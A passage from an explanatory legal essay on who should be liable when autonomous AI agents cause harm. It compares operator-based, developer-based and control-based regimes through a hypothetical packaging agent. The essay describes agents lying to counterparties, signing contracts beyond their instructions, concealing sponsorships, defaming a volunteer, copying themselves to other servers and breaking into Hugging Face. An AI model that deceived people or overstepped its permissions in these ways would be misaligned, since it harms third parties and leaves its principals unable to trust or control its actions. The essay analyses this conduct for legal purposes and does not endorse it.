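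Both Acts set thresholds, although Interface describes them as classifying vehicles by level of autonomy. Engineers and insurers have graded scales for cars, but a claim under the 2018 Act depends on whether the car was driving itself. Amendments in the 2024 Act will make this threshold even clearer, because an authorised car will count as driving itself whenever an authorised feature is on. Questions of degree arise mainly when a court reduces the damages of a victim who was partly at fault.

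Interface also gets some details wrong. It cites the 2024 Act for the idea that users are liable when they are "in charge", and uses this to support user liability at levels 1 to 3, but under that Act the user-in-charge is the person with the immunity. This mistake weakens the argument only slightly, because ordinary drivers, who are liable for how they drive, would have been a better example. The brief also says the 2018 Act shields users from civil claims, but section 2(7) of that Act leaves everybody else's liability unchanged.

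The biggest difference between cars and agents is authorisation. A user-in-charge can safely give up control because the government has approved the car, an identified company is responsible for it, and an insurer will pay. Without that approval, giving up control makes the user's position worse. Under section 53 of the 2024 Act, it is an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless the feature is authorised and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if somebody dies. No government authorised the packaging agent, so its night of unsupervised bargaining may be closer to the offence than to the immunity.

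Interface acknowledges that agents have no comparable approval scheme and concludes that users must take more care in choosing them. There is also no record of how the British scheme works in practice, because Part 1 of the 2024 Act, which contains the authorisation rules, was not yet in force in June 2026.

### Shares of control over a risk

The European Parliament came closer to a true sliding scale in October 2020, when it voted 626 to 25 to ask the European Commission for a new regulation. Parliament's draft, in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), used ideas about operators that came from the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst, according to the University of Vienna's *JURI recommendations on liability regime for AI adopt concept of 'frontend operator'* (2020).

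The draft recognised two kinds of operator. A frontend operator, such as the packaging firm, has some control over a risk from the system and benefits from its operation. A backend operator, such as a builder that runs the agent as an online service, continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support. The draft defined control as any action by an operator that influences how the system works and so how much it exposes others to risk. Parliament expected backend operators to matter more as systems became more autonomous, because software updates would have more influence on what happened.

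Operators of systems on a high-risk list would have been strictly liable. Other operators would have been liable unless they showed they were not at fault, for example by proving that they had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed updates. The packaging owner would have struggled to prove that they had monitored the system. No operator could have escaped liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

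Degrees of control mattered only after the victim had been paid. Each operator was liable to the victim for the whole loss, and one that paid in full could recover from the others according to how much control each had over the risk. Take the supplier's £20,000 loss from the lie about a second site, and assume that the draft covered it. If the firm had 60% of the control and the builder 40%, the supplier could collect £20,000 from the firm, which could recover £8,000 from the builder. If the builder had gone bankrupt, the firm would have borne it all. (Where the builder also counted as a producer, existing product liability law would have applied to it instead.)

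This is probably the best use of a sliding scale, because the supplier gets its money without having to prove who controlled what. The fairness argument still applies, but between two businesses that both chose to get involved. But Parliament gave no method for reaching 60%, and courts never got the chance to develop one. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a narrower directive instead. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that the proposal would have made it easier for victims to prove causation and obtain evidence. The Commission formally withdrew even this narrower proposal in October 2025, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports.

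### Agents that change level during a task

A single level describes an agent badly if its independence varies from one action to the next. The packaging agent worked like a search tool when it read the old contract. It had far more choice in writing its emails, and its signature bound the firm for five years. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines its own five levels by the user's role, from operating the agent directly to only observing it. It treats the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. The same software can therefore operate at several levels, depending on how people set it up for each kind of action.

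*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) avoids the problem by classifying the step that caused the harm. It borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who studied how people act jointly by fitting their plans together. AI agents don't share plans in Bratman's full sense, but a log can show whether an agent's step fitted into its user's plan.

Yao distinguishes three types of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls the software step by step, and ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings applies. In collaborative planning, either the person sets a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. In autonomous drift, the agent replaces the goal with one nobody gave it.

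To classify a harmful step where the agent itself acted, a court would put four questions to the interaction log. For the signature in the packaging case, the answers might look like this:

1. **Did a person set an overall goal?** Yes. The owner asked the agent to renew the contract at the best price.
2. **Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step?** Yes. The supplier offered 6% off for five years, and the agent accepted in order to get the discount.
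3. **Was the step within the agent's stated scope and permissions?** Partly. The agent had access to the e-signature account, but a request to renew a one-year contract hardly covers five years at a higher volume.
4. **Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation?** Yes. The signature had legal consequences and affected another firm.

Yao classifies an unauthorised step as collaborative planning if it is still a means to the user's goal. Yao then applies the test for independent contractors, under which the user's liability depends on whether they controlled or knowingly approved the means. The developer or deployer may be liable for giving the agent so much freedom without spending caps or approval gates. Crossing a high-risk boundary triggers a duty to ask for confirmation, but doesn't change how the step is classified.

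If the agent had speculated in cryptocurrency instead, no chain in the log would lead back to the packaging contract. Yao calls this drift and compares it to an employee's frolic. The user would no longer be vicariously liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. The employment analogy depends on an employee's purpose, and the chain in the log serves as the substitute for it. The lie about a second site would still count as planning, since the agent told it to win the discount.

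When a professional follows an agent's advice, the division of liability depends on what the product disclosed. Yao discusses the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. If a product presents invented cases as retrieved ones, its developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If it clearly labels them as unverified and the lawyers do not check them, the lawyers bear most of the blame.

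The packaging owner's liability would largely depend on how the owner came to switch off approvals months earlier. Yao treats such a choice as part of the log. A waiver that is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk may increase the user's share of the fault, but a blanket waiver does not excuse the developer for everything that follows. The wording of the settings menu could therefore decide the case. An owner learns much less from a setting labelled "Stop asking me" than from one labelled "The agent will be able to sign contracts of any length and value without asking you".

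Classifying steps largely answers the objection about shifting levels, at least when one step clearly caused the harm. It works less well when harm builds up gradually. If the agent had conceded an extra 2% of volume in each of twenty emails, every step would look minor and closely connected to the goal, and the court would have to decide how many steps to judge together. Yao also hasn't yet tested the framework against court decisions.

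### Contractors can be sued

The contractor analogy overlooks that a victim can normally sue the contractor. If an electrician wires a shop badly and a customer is hurt, the shop owner may escape vicarious liability, but the customer can still sue the electrician. An AI agent has no money or insurance and can't be a defendant, so if its operator escapes liability in the same way, the victim needs someone else to sue.

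Yao would hold liable the developer or deployer who built the agent's "unconstrained capability space". That works when a product lets an agent sign contracts with no cap and no approval gate, but the packaging product had a gate, and the owner turned it off. The builder could argue that its design was reasonable, and the owner could argue that the agent chose its own means, as a contractor would. If both arguments succeed, the supplier gets nothing. The owner's argument is weak, because the owner kept the right to instruct the agent and was arguably careless in removing the gate, but the supplier would have to win that dispute before recovering any money.

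Some lawmakers have ruled out the crudest version of this defence. California's AB 316, which Yao cites, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. A Stanford white paper similarly argues that autonomy shouldn't, by itself, create a responsibility gap, as Lee, Ryan and colleagues explain in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026). Defendants can still blame each other, so a control-based scheme needs something like the British insurer or Parliament's joint liability to protect victims while they argue. Yao accepts that strict liability, compulsory insurance or compensation funds are better when the liable party can't pay.

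Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, is more worried about agents that have no responsible party. In a 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Weinstock grades agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how closely they are tied to a responsible party who can control them. An airline chatbot that offers an unauthorised discount is a Pomeranian, because it poses little danger and clearly has an owner. Military AI is a pitbull, dangerous but owned. A fox has no owner but does limited harm, while a wolf might empty someone's cryptocurrency wallet and leave the victim with nobody to sue. The packaging agent is probably closer to a pitbull, because it can commit its firm to large sums.

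Weinstock's fox is an agent that spread false rumours about a volunteer who had rejected its code. Yao describes what appears to be the same incident, but in that account the agent had an operator, who gave it broad freedom and did not review the post. An agent can therefore look ownerless simply because nobody has found its owner yet. Weinstock suggests that banking websites could refuse any agent without the equivalent of a collar identifying its owner, which would help with this problem. Weinstock also raises the possibility of something like incorporation, so that people could sue an agent directly. That would make the contractor analogy closer, though a victim would gain little from suing an agent with no assets or insurance.

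The comparison with dogs doesn't fully support the view that liability should fall as control falls. Interface itself uses a dog bite to illustrate strict liability. Under that rule, the owner pays even after taking every reasonable precaution, and the amount doesn't depend on how much control they had over the dog.

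## The view that operators should answer whatever control they had

Some lawyers would hold anyone who runs an AI agent liable for the harm it causes, however little control they had, as a dog owner is liable for the dog. If the packaging agent's lie about a second site costs the supplier £20,000, the firm would owe the whole sum, whether its owner read every email or none of them.

The argument starts from the firm's choice to let software negotiate, which got it a discount and a free evening. If the firm did not have to compensate anyone for the lie, it would keep those benefits while someone who never agreed to the arrangement bore the loss.

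The supplier also can't see the firm's settings. To prove how much control the firm had, the supplier would have to find out whether the product had an approval step, who switched it off and what the settings menu showed them. The firm and the builder hold those records, and getting and interpreting them could cost much of the £20,000. If liability doesn't depend on control, the supplier doesn't need to find out any of this.

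Losing control is also an ordinary risk of using agents, since people use them to avoid having to watch. An owner who pleads that they were asleep was relying on the agent to work unwatched, which is why they bought it.

Economists add that liability rules affect how much people use risky things, as well as how carefully they use them. Suppose an agent saves a firm £300 a year but causes other people an average of £500 a year in losses, even with sensible settings. If the firm pays for those losses only when it is careless, it has reason to keep using the agent. If it pays regardless, it will go back to negotiating by hand. Paying regardless also means that no judge has to decide which settings were sensible.

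Under such a rule, operators would still have a reason to keep control. If the approval step would have caught the lie, leaving it on would have saved the firm £20,000.

### Enterprise risk

Judges have justified employers' liability in a similar way. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk sailor returned at night to a Coast Guard ship in a floating dry dock and, for no apparent reason, turned wheels on the dock wall that opened valves and let in water. The ship slid off its blocks, and part of the dock sank. The sailor was not serving the Coast Guard, and no officer could have predicted what he did, but a federal appeals court held the government liable. Judge Henry Friendly wrote that a business can't fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are "characteristic of its activities", and sailors coming back drunk from shore leave are characteristic of running a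 ship.

Under Friendly's test, the government would not have been liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because any drinker might do that.

If a firm's agent abandoned its task and drifted into cryptocurrency speculation, Yao would release the firm from liability. On Friendly's reasoning, the firm would be liable because such drift is a characteristic accident of delegating to this kind of software. Many American courts are less generous to victims than Friendly was, and under the newer Restatement rule it still matters whom the employee meant to serve.

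The UK Supreme Court gave a fuller list of reasons in 2012, when it held a Catholic teaching order liable for abuse by its members at a school. Lord Phillips said that an employer usually has more money or insurance than the worker, that the worker was acting on its behalf, that the work was probably part of its business, and that it created the risk by assigning the work. Control came last on his list, and he thought that nowadays it means the ability to direct what an employee does, not how. Most operators of AI agents can direct what their agents do.

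### Dangerous animals

People who keep dangerous animals face a stricter rule. Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, with a few exceptions, such as when the victim was entirely at fault. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), decided under the older common law, a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a performer. The elephant was well trained and normally gentle, but the circus still had to pay.

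The Act also covers lost control. If a tiger escapes, its last keeper remains its keeper until somebody else takes over, so they can't avoid liability on the grounds that they no longer possessed the tiger. An equivalent rule for AI would keep an operator liable for an agent that had copied itself to somebody else's server.

However, most agents are more like dogs and horses than tigers, since they are useful and usually harmless. At common law, the keeper of a tame animal was strictly liable only if they knew that particular animal was dangerous. If courts treated agents similarly, an operator's knowledge would matter more than its control. The packaging firm, for example, would be strictly liable for the lie only if it knew the agent had lied before.

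The animal rule also doesn't transfer well to business losses. If the agent honestly negotiates a better deal with a new supplier, the old supplier loses money, and nobody thinks the firm should compensate it. The employer's rule avoids this problem because it applies only when the employee has committed a wrong. A court could hold the firm liable for an agent's act if a human assistant would have committed a wrong by doing the same thing. The employer's rule seems the better version of the view for most agents, with the animal rule reserved for those that can do serious physical damage.

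### The employee who can't pay

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, develops the comparison with employers. A wrongdoer is "judgment-proof" if they have no money to pay damages. When an employee is judgment-proof, the victim turns to the employer. Lior treats every AI system as a judgment-proof agent and would hold its human principal strictly liable, because the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, while the victim can't take precautions against it. Lior borrows an illustration from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, in which a rabbi answers for the damage done by a golem, the clay servant of Jewish folklore.

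Lior also considers comparisons with products, animals, enslaved people and electronic persons. Lior argues that each comparison ends in a search for the human who must pay, and so reduces to a principal, an agent and a victim.

That search is the hard part of the proposal. Lior describes principals as the people in control of an AI system, so finding them means settling the dispute about control first. The packaging firm chose the agent's goal, but the builder can change the agent's behavior overnight with an update. Lior accepts that a system may have several principals. If each of them owed the supplier the full amount, the supplier could leave them to argue about control among themselves, as under the European Parliament's 2020 draft.

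### Blaming the chatbot

No legislature has yet adopted Lior's rule for AI agents in general, but courts and officials have been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim decided by a British Columbia tribunal in February 2024. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother died, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline later refused him the refund.

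Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, according to Business Law Today. It also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It replied that the chatbot was "just a part of" the airline's website, in a passage that Low (2024), in *Re*, singled out for other private-law scholars. Air Canada's argument was weak even if the chatbot counted as a representative, because companies often have to answer for what their human representatives tell customers.

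But Air Canada lost because it had been careless. The tribunal found that it "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found negligence, along with a duty of care, a false statement, reliance and loss. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that this was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

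Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar argument at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. He argued that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan calls this the clearest message yet from an administration official on liability for autonomous agents, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it doing what people had told it to do.

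His argument works well against the packaging owner who asked for a five-year deal, but less well for the lie, which nobody told the agent to tell. Ferguson's remarks aren't law, as Brinsa notes, and he has previously taken a narrower view of liability. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He thought a company that supplies a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. So Ferguson rejects the excuse that the software acted alone, but he still seems to care a good deal about who directed it and what they knew.

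### California's AB 316

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". A legislative analysis gives the examples of an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient and one that writes something defamatory, where the defendant might otherwise claim that the system's independence absolves them.

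The section still lets defendants present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". The original January version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) had no such provision. The Senate clarified the rules on defences and evidence in September, a month before the governor signed the bill.

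AB 316 therefore removes an excuse without imposing strict liability, as Lee and colleagues also point out. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The difference is easiest to see by going through what the packaging firm might argue if the supplier sued it for negligence over the lie:

| The firm's argument | Under AB 316 | If operators were strictly liable |
|---|---|---|
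| The agent did it by itself | Barred | No help |
| We set it up and supervised it with reasonable care | Can defeat the claim | No help |
| Nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm | Can defeat the claim | Little help |
| The lie didn't cause the loss | Can defeat the claim | Can defeat the claim |
| The builder was also at fault | Can reduce the firm's share | May help only to recover money from the builder |

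The second row matters most for the view that control is irrelevant. Under AB 316, an operator who used caps, approvals and alerts sensibly can still win because of them. The third row may be difficult for courts, because "nobody could have foreseen that the agent would invent a second site" is close to the barred argument that "the agent did it by itself". Judges will have to decide how much of that argument operators can still use as evidence about foreseeability.

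These remaining defences matter more if governments rely on lawsuits to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts warn that US law may not cover rogue agents. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that experts on an October panel also thought existing laws may not cover every risk from autonomous AI.

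### Whose act and whose intention

Before a court can decide whether an operator is liable, it has to decide whether the agent's act counts as the operator's. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on this, which countries can choose to enact (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the model law, if the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an automated action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected result alone doesn't change this.

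Control plays a small part in identifying that person. The guide lists control over the system's settings and over the action as possible factors, along with who deployed the system, who benefited, the nature of the contract and trade customs. The test identifies whoever has the strongest link to the action, even if that person doesn't know about each step the system takes. On these factors, the five-year signature counts as the packaging firm's.

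Under an optional article, the supplier couldn't rely on the signature if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier also knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. The second condition might be met if the firm had renewed for one year at a time for a decade and had just told the supplier that its sales were falling. But the firm would struggle to show that it could not reasonably have expected an odd contract, because the owner gave a vague instruction to an agent with an uncapped signing account.

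UNCITRAL's guide states that attribution identifies the person behind an action but doesn't settle liability. Other law determines the consequences, and users can still bring claims against the company that supplied the system. The model law therefore supports only the first step of the argument for operator liability.

Holding operators liable is harder where the law requires intention. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a US Senate subcommittee that hacking laws extend poorly to agents. To break the main federal statute, somebody must "intentionally access" a computer. If the packaging agent broke into the supplier's system to read its price list, the owner would not have intended it, and the agent isn't a person. Even if the law barred the owner from using the excuse that the AI did it, there would still be no person who intended the access.

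According to Lee and colleagues, the Stanford white paper on autonomy and responsibility gaps, by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, calls AI systems "phantom agents" because they act in ways that affect people's legal rights but the law doesn't recognise them as responsible. Gervais and Nay would continue to deny AI systems legal personhood, but they treat that as a separate question from how the law assigns intention and responsibility for what the systems do. Courts already infer a person's intention from conduct and impute intentions to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay think courts could similarly treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then attribute that conduct to people or organisations.

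They suggest five factors, and the packaging lie shows how each might apply:

- **Autonomy and initiative**, meaning the gap between what a person directed and what the system did. The gap is wide, because nobody asked for a lie.
- **Goal persistence.** This would count for more if the agent repeated its story when the supplier hesitated.
- **Inducement of reliance**, or whether the designers meant the system to win people's trust. Emails in the firm's name probably encouraged the supplier to believe it.
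- **Opacity.** A good log might explain where the lie came from.
- **Deployment context.** A packaging contract is a fairly low-risk setting.

The first factor seems to count against the idea that liability should fall as agents become more independent. A wider gap between instruction and conduct makes it easier to treat the conduct as intentional, and so to hold somebody responsible. But the factors don't determine who that is. Gervais and Nay include developers, integrators, deployers and users among the candidates, so their framework rules out the conclusion that nobody is liable, but it doesn't show that the operator should be.

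### A consumer with a $20-a-month agent

The case for operator liability is much weaker when the operator is an ordinary consumer. Suppose a student pays $20 a month for an agent and asks it to get a place in a popular gym class. A defect makes the agent send the gym thousands of requests a minute. The booking system fails for a weekend, and the gym loses $60,000, which is 250 times what the student pays for the agent in a year.

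Making the student pay would be crushing, and it probably wouldn't help the gym much, since the student would go bankrupt before paying in full. The cost would also fall on someone who can't see the defect, instead of on the builder, which could correct it for every customer with one update.

Insurance is the obvious reply. If one user in 10,000 causes a loss like this each year, the average cost is $6 per user, or 50 cents a month before the insurer's own costs. A builder could include the cover in the subscription. An insurer that could recover its payments from the builder, as British car insurers can from manufacturers, would also press the builder to fix the defect. But agents from the same builder share the same faults. If a bad update caused 10,000 such losses in one weekend, the claims would come to $600 million. Nuclear power also carries a risk of rare but very large losses. The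 American Price-Anderson Act requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and it caps their total liability. Agents would probably need something similar only for catastrophic harms.

Another reply is indemnity, a promise by the builder to reimburse the student. A builder has little reason to offer this, and its standard terms may cap what it owes at a year's fees. Under that cap, the student would recover $240 and still owe $59,760. To protect the student, legislators would have to make indemnity compulsory and forbid such caps, and the builder would then bear most of the loss anyway.

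The simplest answer is to apply the rule only to businesses. The enterprise-risk argument is about businesses, which earn money from the activity and can spread losses across their customers. Consumers would still be liable for their own carelessness, for example if the student told the agent to keep trying after the gym complained. European lawyers already treat the two groups separately in contract law. The European Law Institute adopted model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025, but it has not yet approved the separate terms for businesses that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) drafted in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

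The line between personal and business use would have to be drawn carefully, because a freelance designer may use the same $20 agent to book a gym class and to chase a client's invoice. Classifying each task by its purpose would settle most of these cases. The packaging firm would clearly fall on the business side, and with twelve people it could reasonably insure against a £20,000 claim. But the gym would get nothing from a student who had not been careless, and would have to claim against the builder instead.

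## The view that developers hold the control that matters

Some scholars and legislators want most victims of AI agents to bring their claims against the developer, as the gym would have to. They argue that developers determine most of what an agent will do before any operator gives it an instruction, and that developers should be liable because they have that control.

Before the packaging owner typed one sentence on Monday evening, training had already shaped whether the agent would question a vague instruction or guess at its meaning, and whether it would lie to win a discount. The builder had decided that the agent could sign contracts, that its signing account would start without a cap, and that customers could switch off approvals permanently. An update the week before might have changed the agent's bargaining without the owner noticing.

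The builder was also better able to control the agent overnight. At 2.14 a.m. the owner was asleep, but the agent was running on the builder's servers. The builder could have programmed them to hold any contract that was much longer than the previous one until somebody confirmed it, or to shut down an agent that was behaving oddly.

Developers can learn from far more mistakes than operators can. Suppose the agent lies in one negotiation out of 2,000, and 10,000 firms each use it for 40 negotiations a year. A typical firm would encounter a lie once in 50 years, so its owner would probably never suspect a problem. The developer's logs would contain about 200 lies a year.

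### Shadow principals

In agency law, a principal is the person for whom an agent acts. The legal scholar Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers are "shadow principals" who influence an AI agent while it appears to act for its user. On this view, the packaging firm is not its agent's only principal. Lee calls the developers' influence "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete", and thinks current agency law can't deal with it properly but should be adapted rather than abandoned. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the same term more broadly, to include platforms and advertisers.

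The danger is clearest when a developer has something to gain. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450 but picks the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, but the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

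Language models sometimes behave like this. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites tests of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. If the supplier had been paying the packaging agent's builder a commission on long contracts, the owner could have read every email without discovering why the agent favoured a five-year contract.

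Without a commission, it matters more that the builder's control is incomplete. The builder shaped how the agent bargains in general but did not choose this deal. By the standards international courts apply to armed groups, that is closer to overall control than to effective control.

### A stack of controlling parties

Agency law assumes a pair, one principal and one agent. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents don't fit this pattern because several parties shape each agent's behaviour. In the packaging deal, their roles might look like this:

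| Party | What it controls | Its part in the packaging deal |
|---|---|---|
| Model trainer | The model's weights, the numbers that training produces | How readily the agent lies or accepts a bad term |
| Model host | Filters and other policies for running the model | Whether a filter catches the lie |
| Agent developer | Standing instructions, tools and approval steps | Whether approvals are on by default |
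| Tool provider | Outside services that the agent uses | Whether the e-signature service offers a cap |
| Operator | The goal and the permissions | "Best price", with approvals off |

One company may fill several of these roles. According to Cheong and colleagues, the user can't observe or modify the weights, standing instructions, tools, filters or surrounding software. This claim is too strong for many business products. The packaging owner, for example, removed an approval step and could have set a cap. The claim is roughly right for the agent's lie, because no setting in the menu would have made the agent more honest.

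The stack also complicates the argument for developer liability, because any one developer may have little control. Cheong and colleagues warn that holding every contributor liable would penalise some who have little practical influence. Without internal records, an outsider also can't tell whether a harmful output came from careless testing, a risk the company knew about, or a deliberate trade-off to prevent something worse. They suggest strict liability for defined categories of harm, and rules that shift the burden of proof to defendants who hold the evidence.

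### Mobley v. Workday

An American court has let people sue an AI vendor over decisions its customers would otherwise have made themselves. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. One rejection came at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

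American employment discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's claims of discriminatory effects to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to Workday. According to Mobley, the software took part in the decisions rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. In May 2025, Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated.

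Workday itself is the "agent" in this case, which avoids the problem that software isn't a legal person. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) applies similar reasoning to software that makes transactions. The customer could be the principal and the software's provider the agent, which could make the provider liable.

This theory would help the packaging supplier less than it helps Mobley. He can rely on statutes that expressly cover agents, while the supplier would have to rely on ordinary agency law. The theory also wouldn't free the packaging firm from liability, because principals are often liable for what agents say while working for them.

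### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union has written developers' continuing control into its liability law. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products and counts software as a product. The preamble to the adopted text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), confirms that this includes cloud software and that the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. A company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer. If the defect lies in the language model, the victim can usually claim the full amount from either the model's developer or the company that built it into the agent.

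Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The new Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from something still within the "manufacturer's control", such as software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A manufacturer has control if it supplies a component, update or modification, or consents to somebody else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates, whether or not it does, which is a test of capacity like the drink-driving rule in *Fleck*.

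The test has limits. A builder controls an e-signature connection that it supplies as part of its agent, but not every service a customer might plug in. The preamble also excuses a manufacturer that supplied a safety update if the product's owner failed to install it.

Unpredictability is a weak defence for manufacturers. According to the preamble to the EU Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer has a defence if the science available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. But developers would struggle to use this defence when an AI system lies, because researchers have known about such lying for years. Countries may also restrict or exclude the defence, and Finland plans to keep its existing exclusion, according to Reed Smith's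 *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a victim has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Victims don't have to explain how the AI system works to qualify for this help. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions, but a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what they owe. A developer therefore owes an injured stranger the same amount even if the operator was careless, although the victim's own carelessness may reduce it.

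Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Purely financial loss |
| Damage to property, including property used partly for work | Damage to property used only for work |
| Loss of private data | Loss of data used for work |
| Financial losses that result from the harms above | Discrimination or privacy violations by themselves |

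The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that date, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished writing the rules into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five, including Spain, with no known progress. Victims generally can't use a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, though an update that substantially changes an agent may make it a new product.

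### The Directive and the packaging deal

Even if both firms were in the EU and the agent came under the new rules, the supplier couldn't use the Directive to recover the £20,000 it lost because of the lie about a second site, since it is a company and lost only money. A sole trader couldn't recover the loss either, because the Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, even for human beings. The worker the supplier hired couldn't claim for lost wages, and the packaging firm couldn't claim for its bad contract.

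Suppose a defect also made the agent send a file that wiped a laptop belonging to the supplier's sales manager. The manager pays €600 to recover family photographs, and the supplier loses €15,000 because a customer list is gone. Under the Directive, the manager could claim the €600, but nobody could claim the €15,000.

An agent that negotiates, buys and signs is most likely to cause financial harm, so the Directive's strict liability for developers leaves out much of the damage that office agents are likely to do. The Directive doesn't prevent claims under national contract or negligence law, but the supplier would then have to argue again about who was careless.

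### Proposals to go further

American legislators have proposed wider rules. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The packaging lie seems to qualify, since nobody asked for it. If the clause covers financial losses, the supplier could sue a developer even though it would get nothing under the Directive. California's AB 316 is already law, but it only removes a defense. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes another bill, the CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan, under which outsiders such as the supplier could more easily take an AI developer to court.

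Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to add to the Directive. In October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for a new AI liability law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act is enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants the law to cover development and testing. That could close a gap in the Directive, which lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that it never marketed the product or put it into service. That exemption might cover an agent that escapes during a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a similar idea for models capable of cyberattacks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

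### What only the operator knows

The packaging deal also exposes a weakness in the case against developers. The developer didn't know how much packaging the firm could use, and it didn't type the instruction or switch off the approvals. An agent that is harmless when it books meeting rooms may be dangerous when it has a signing account, but a developer with thousands of customers can't learn each one's business.

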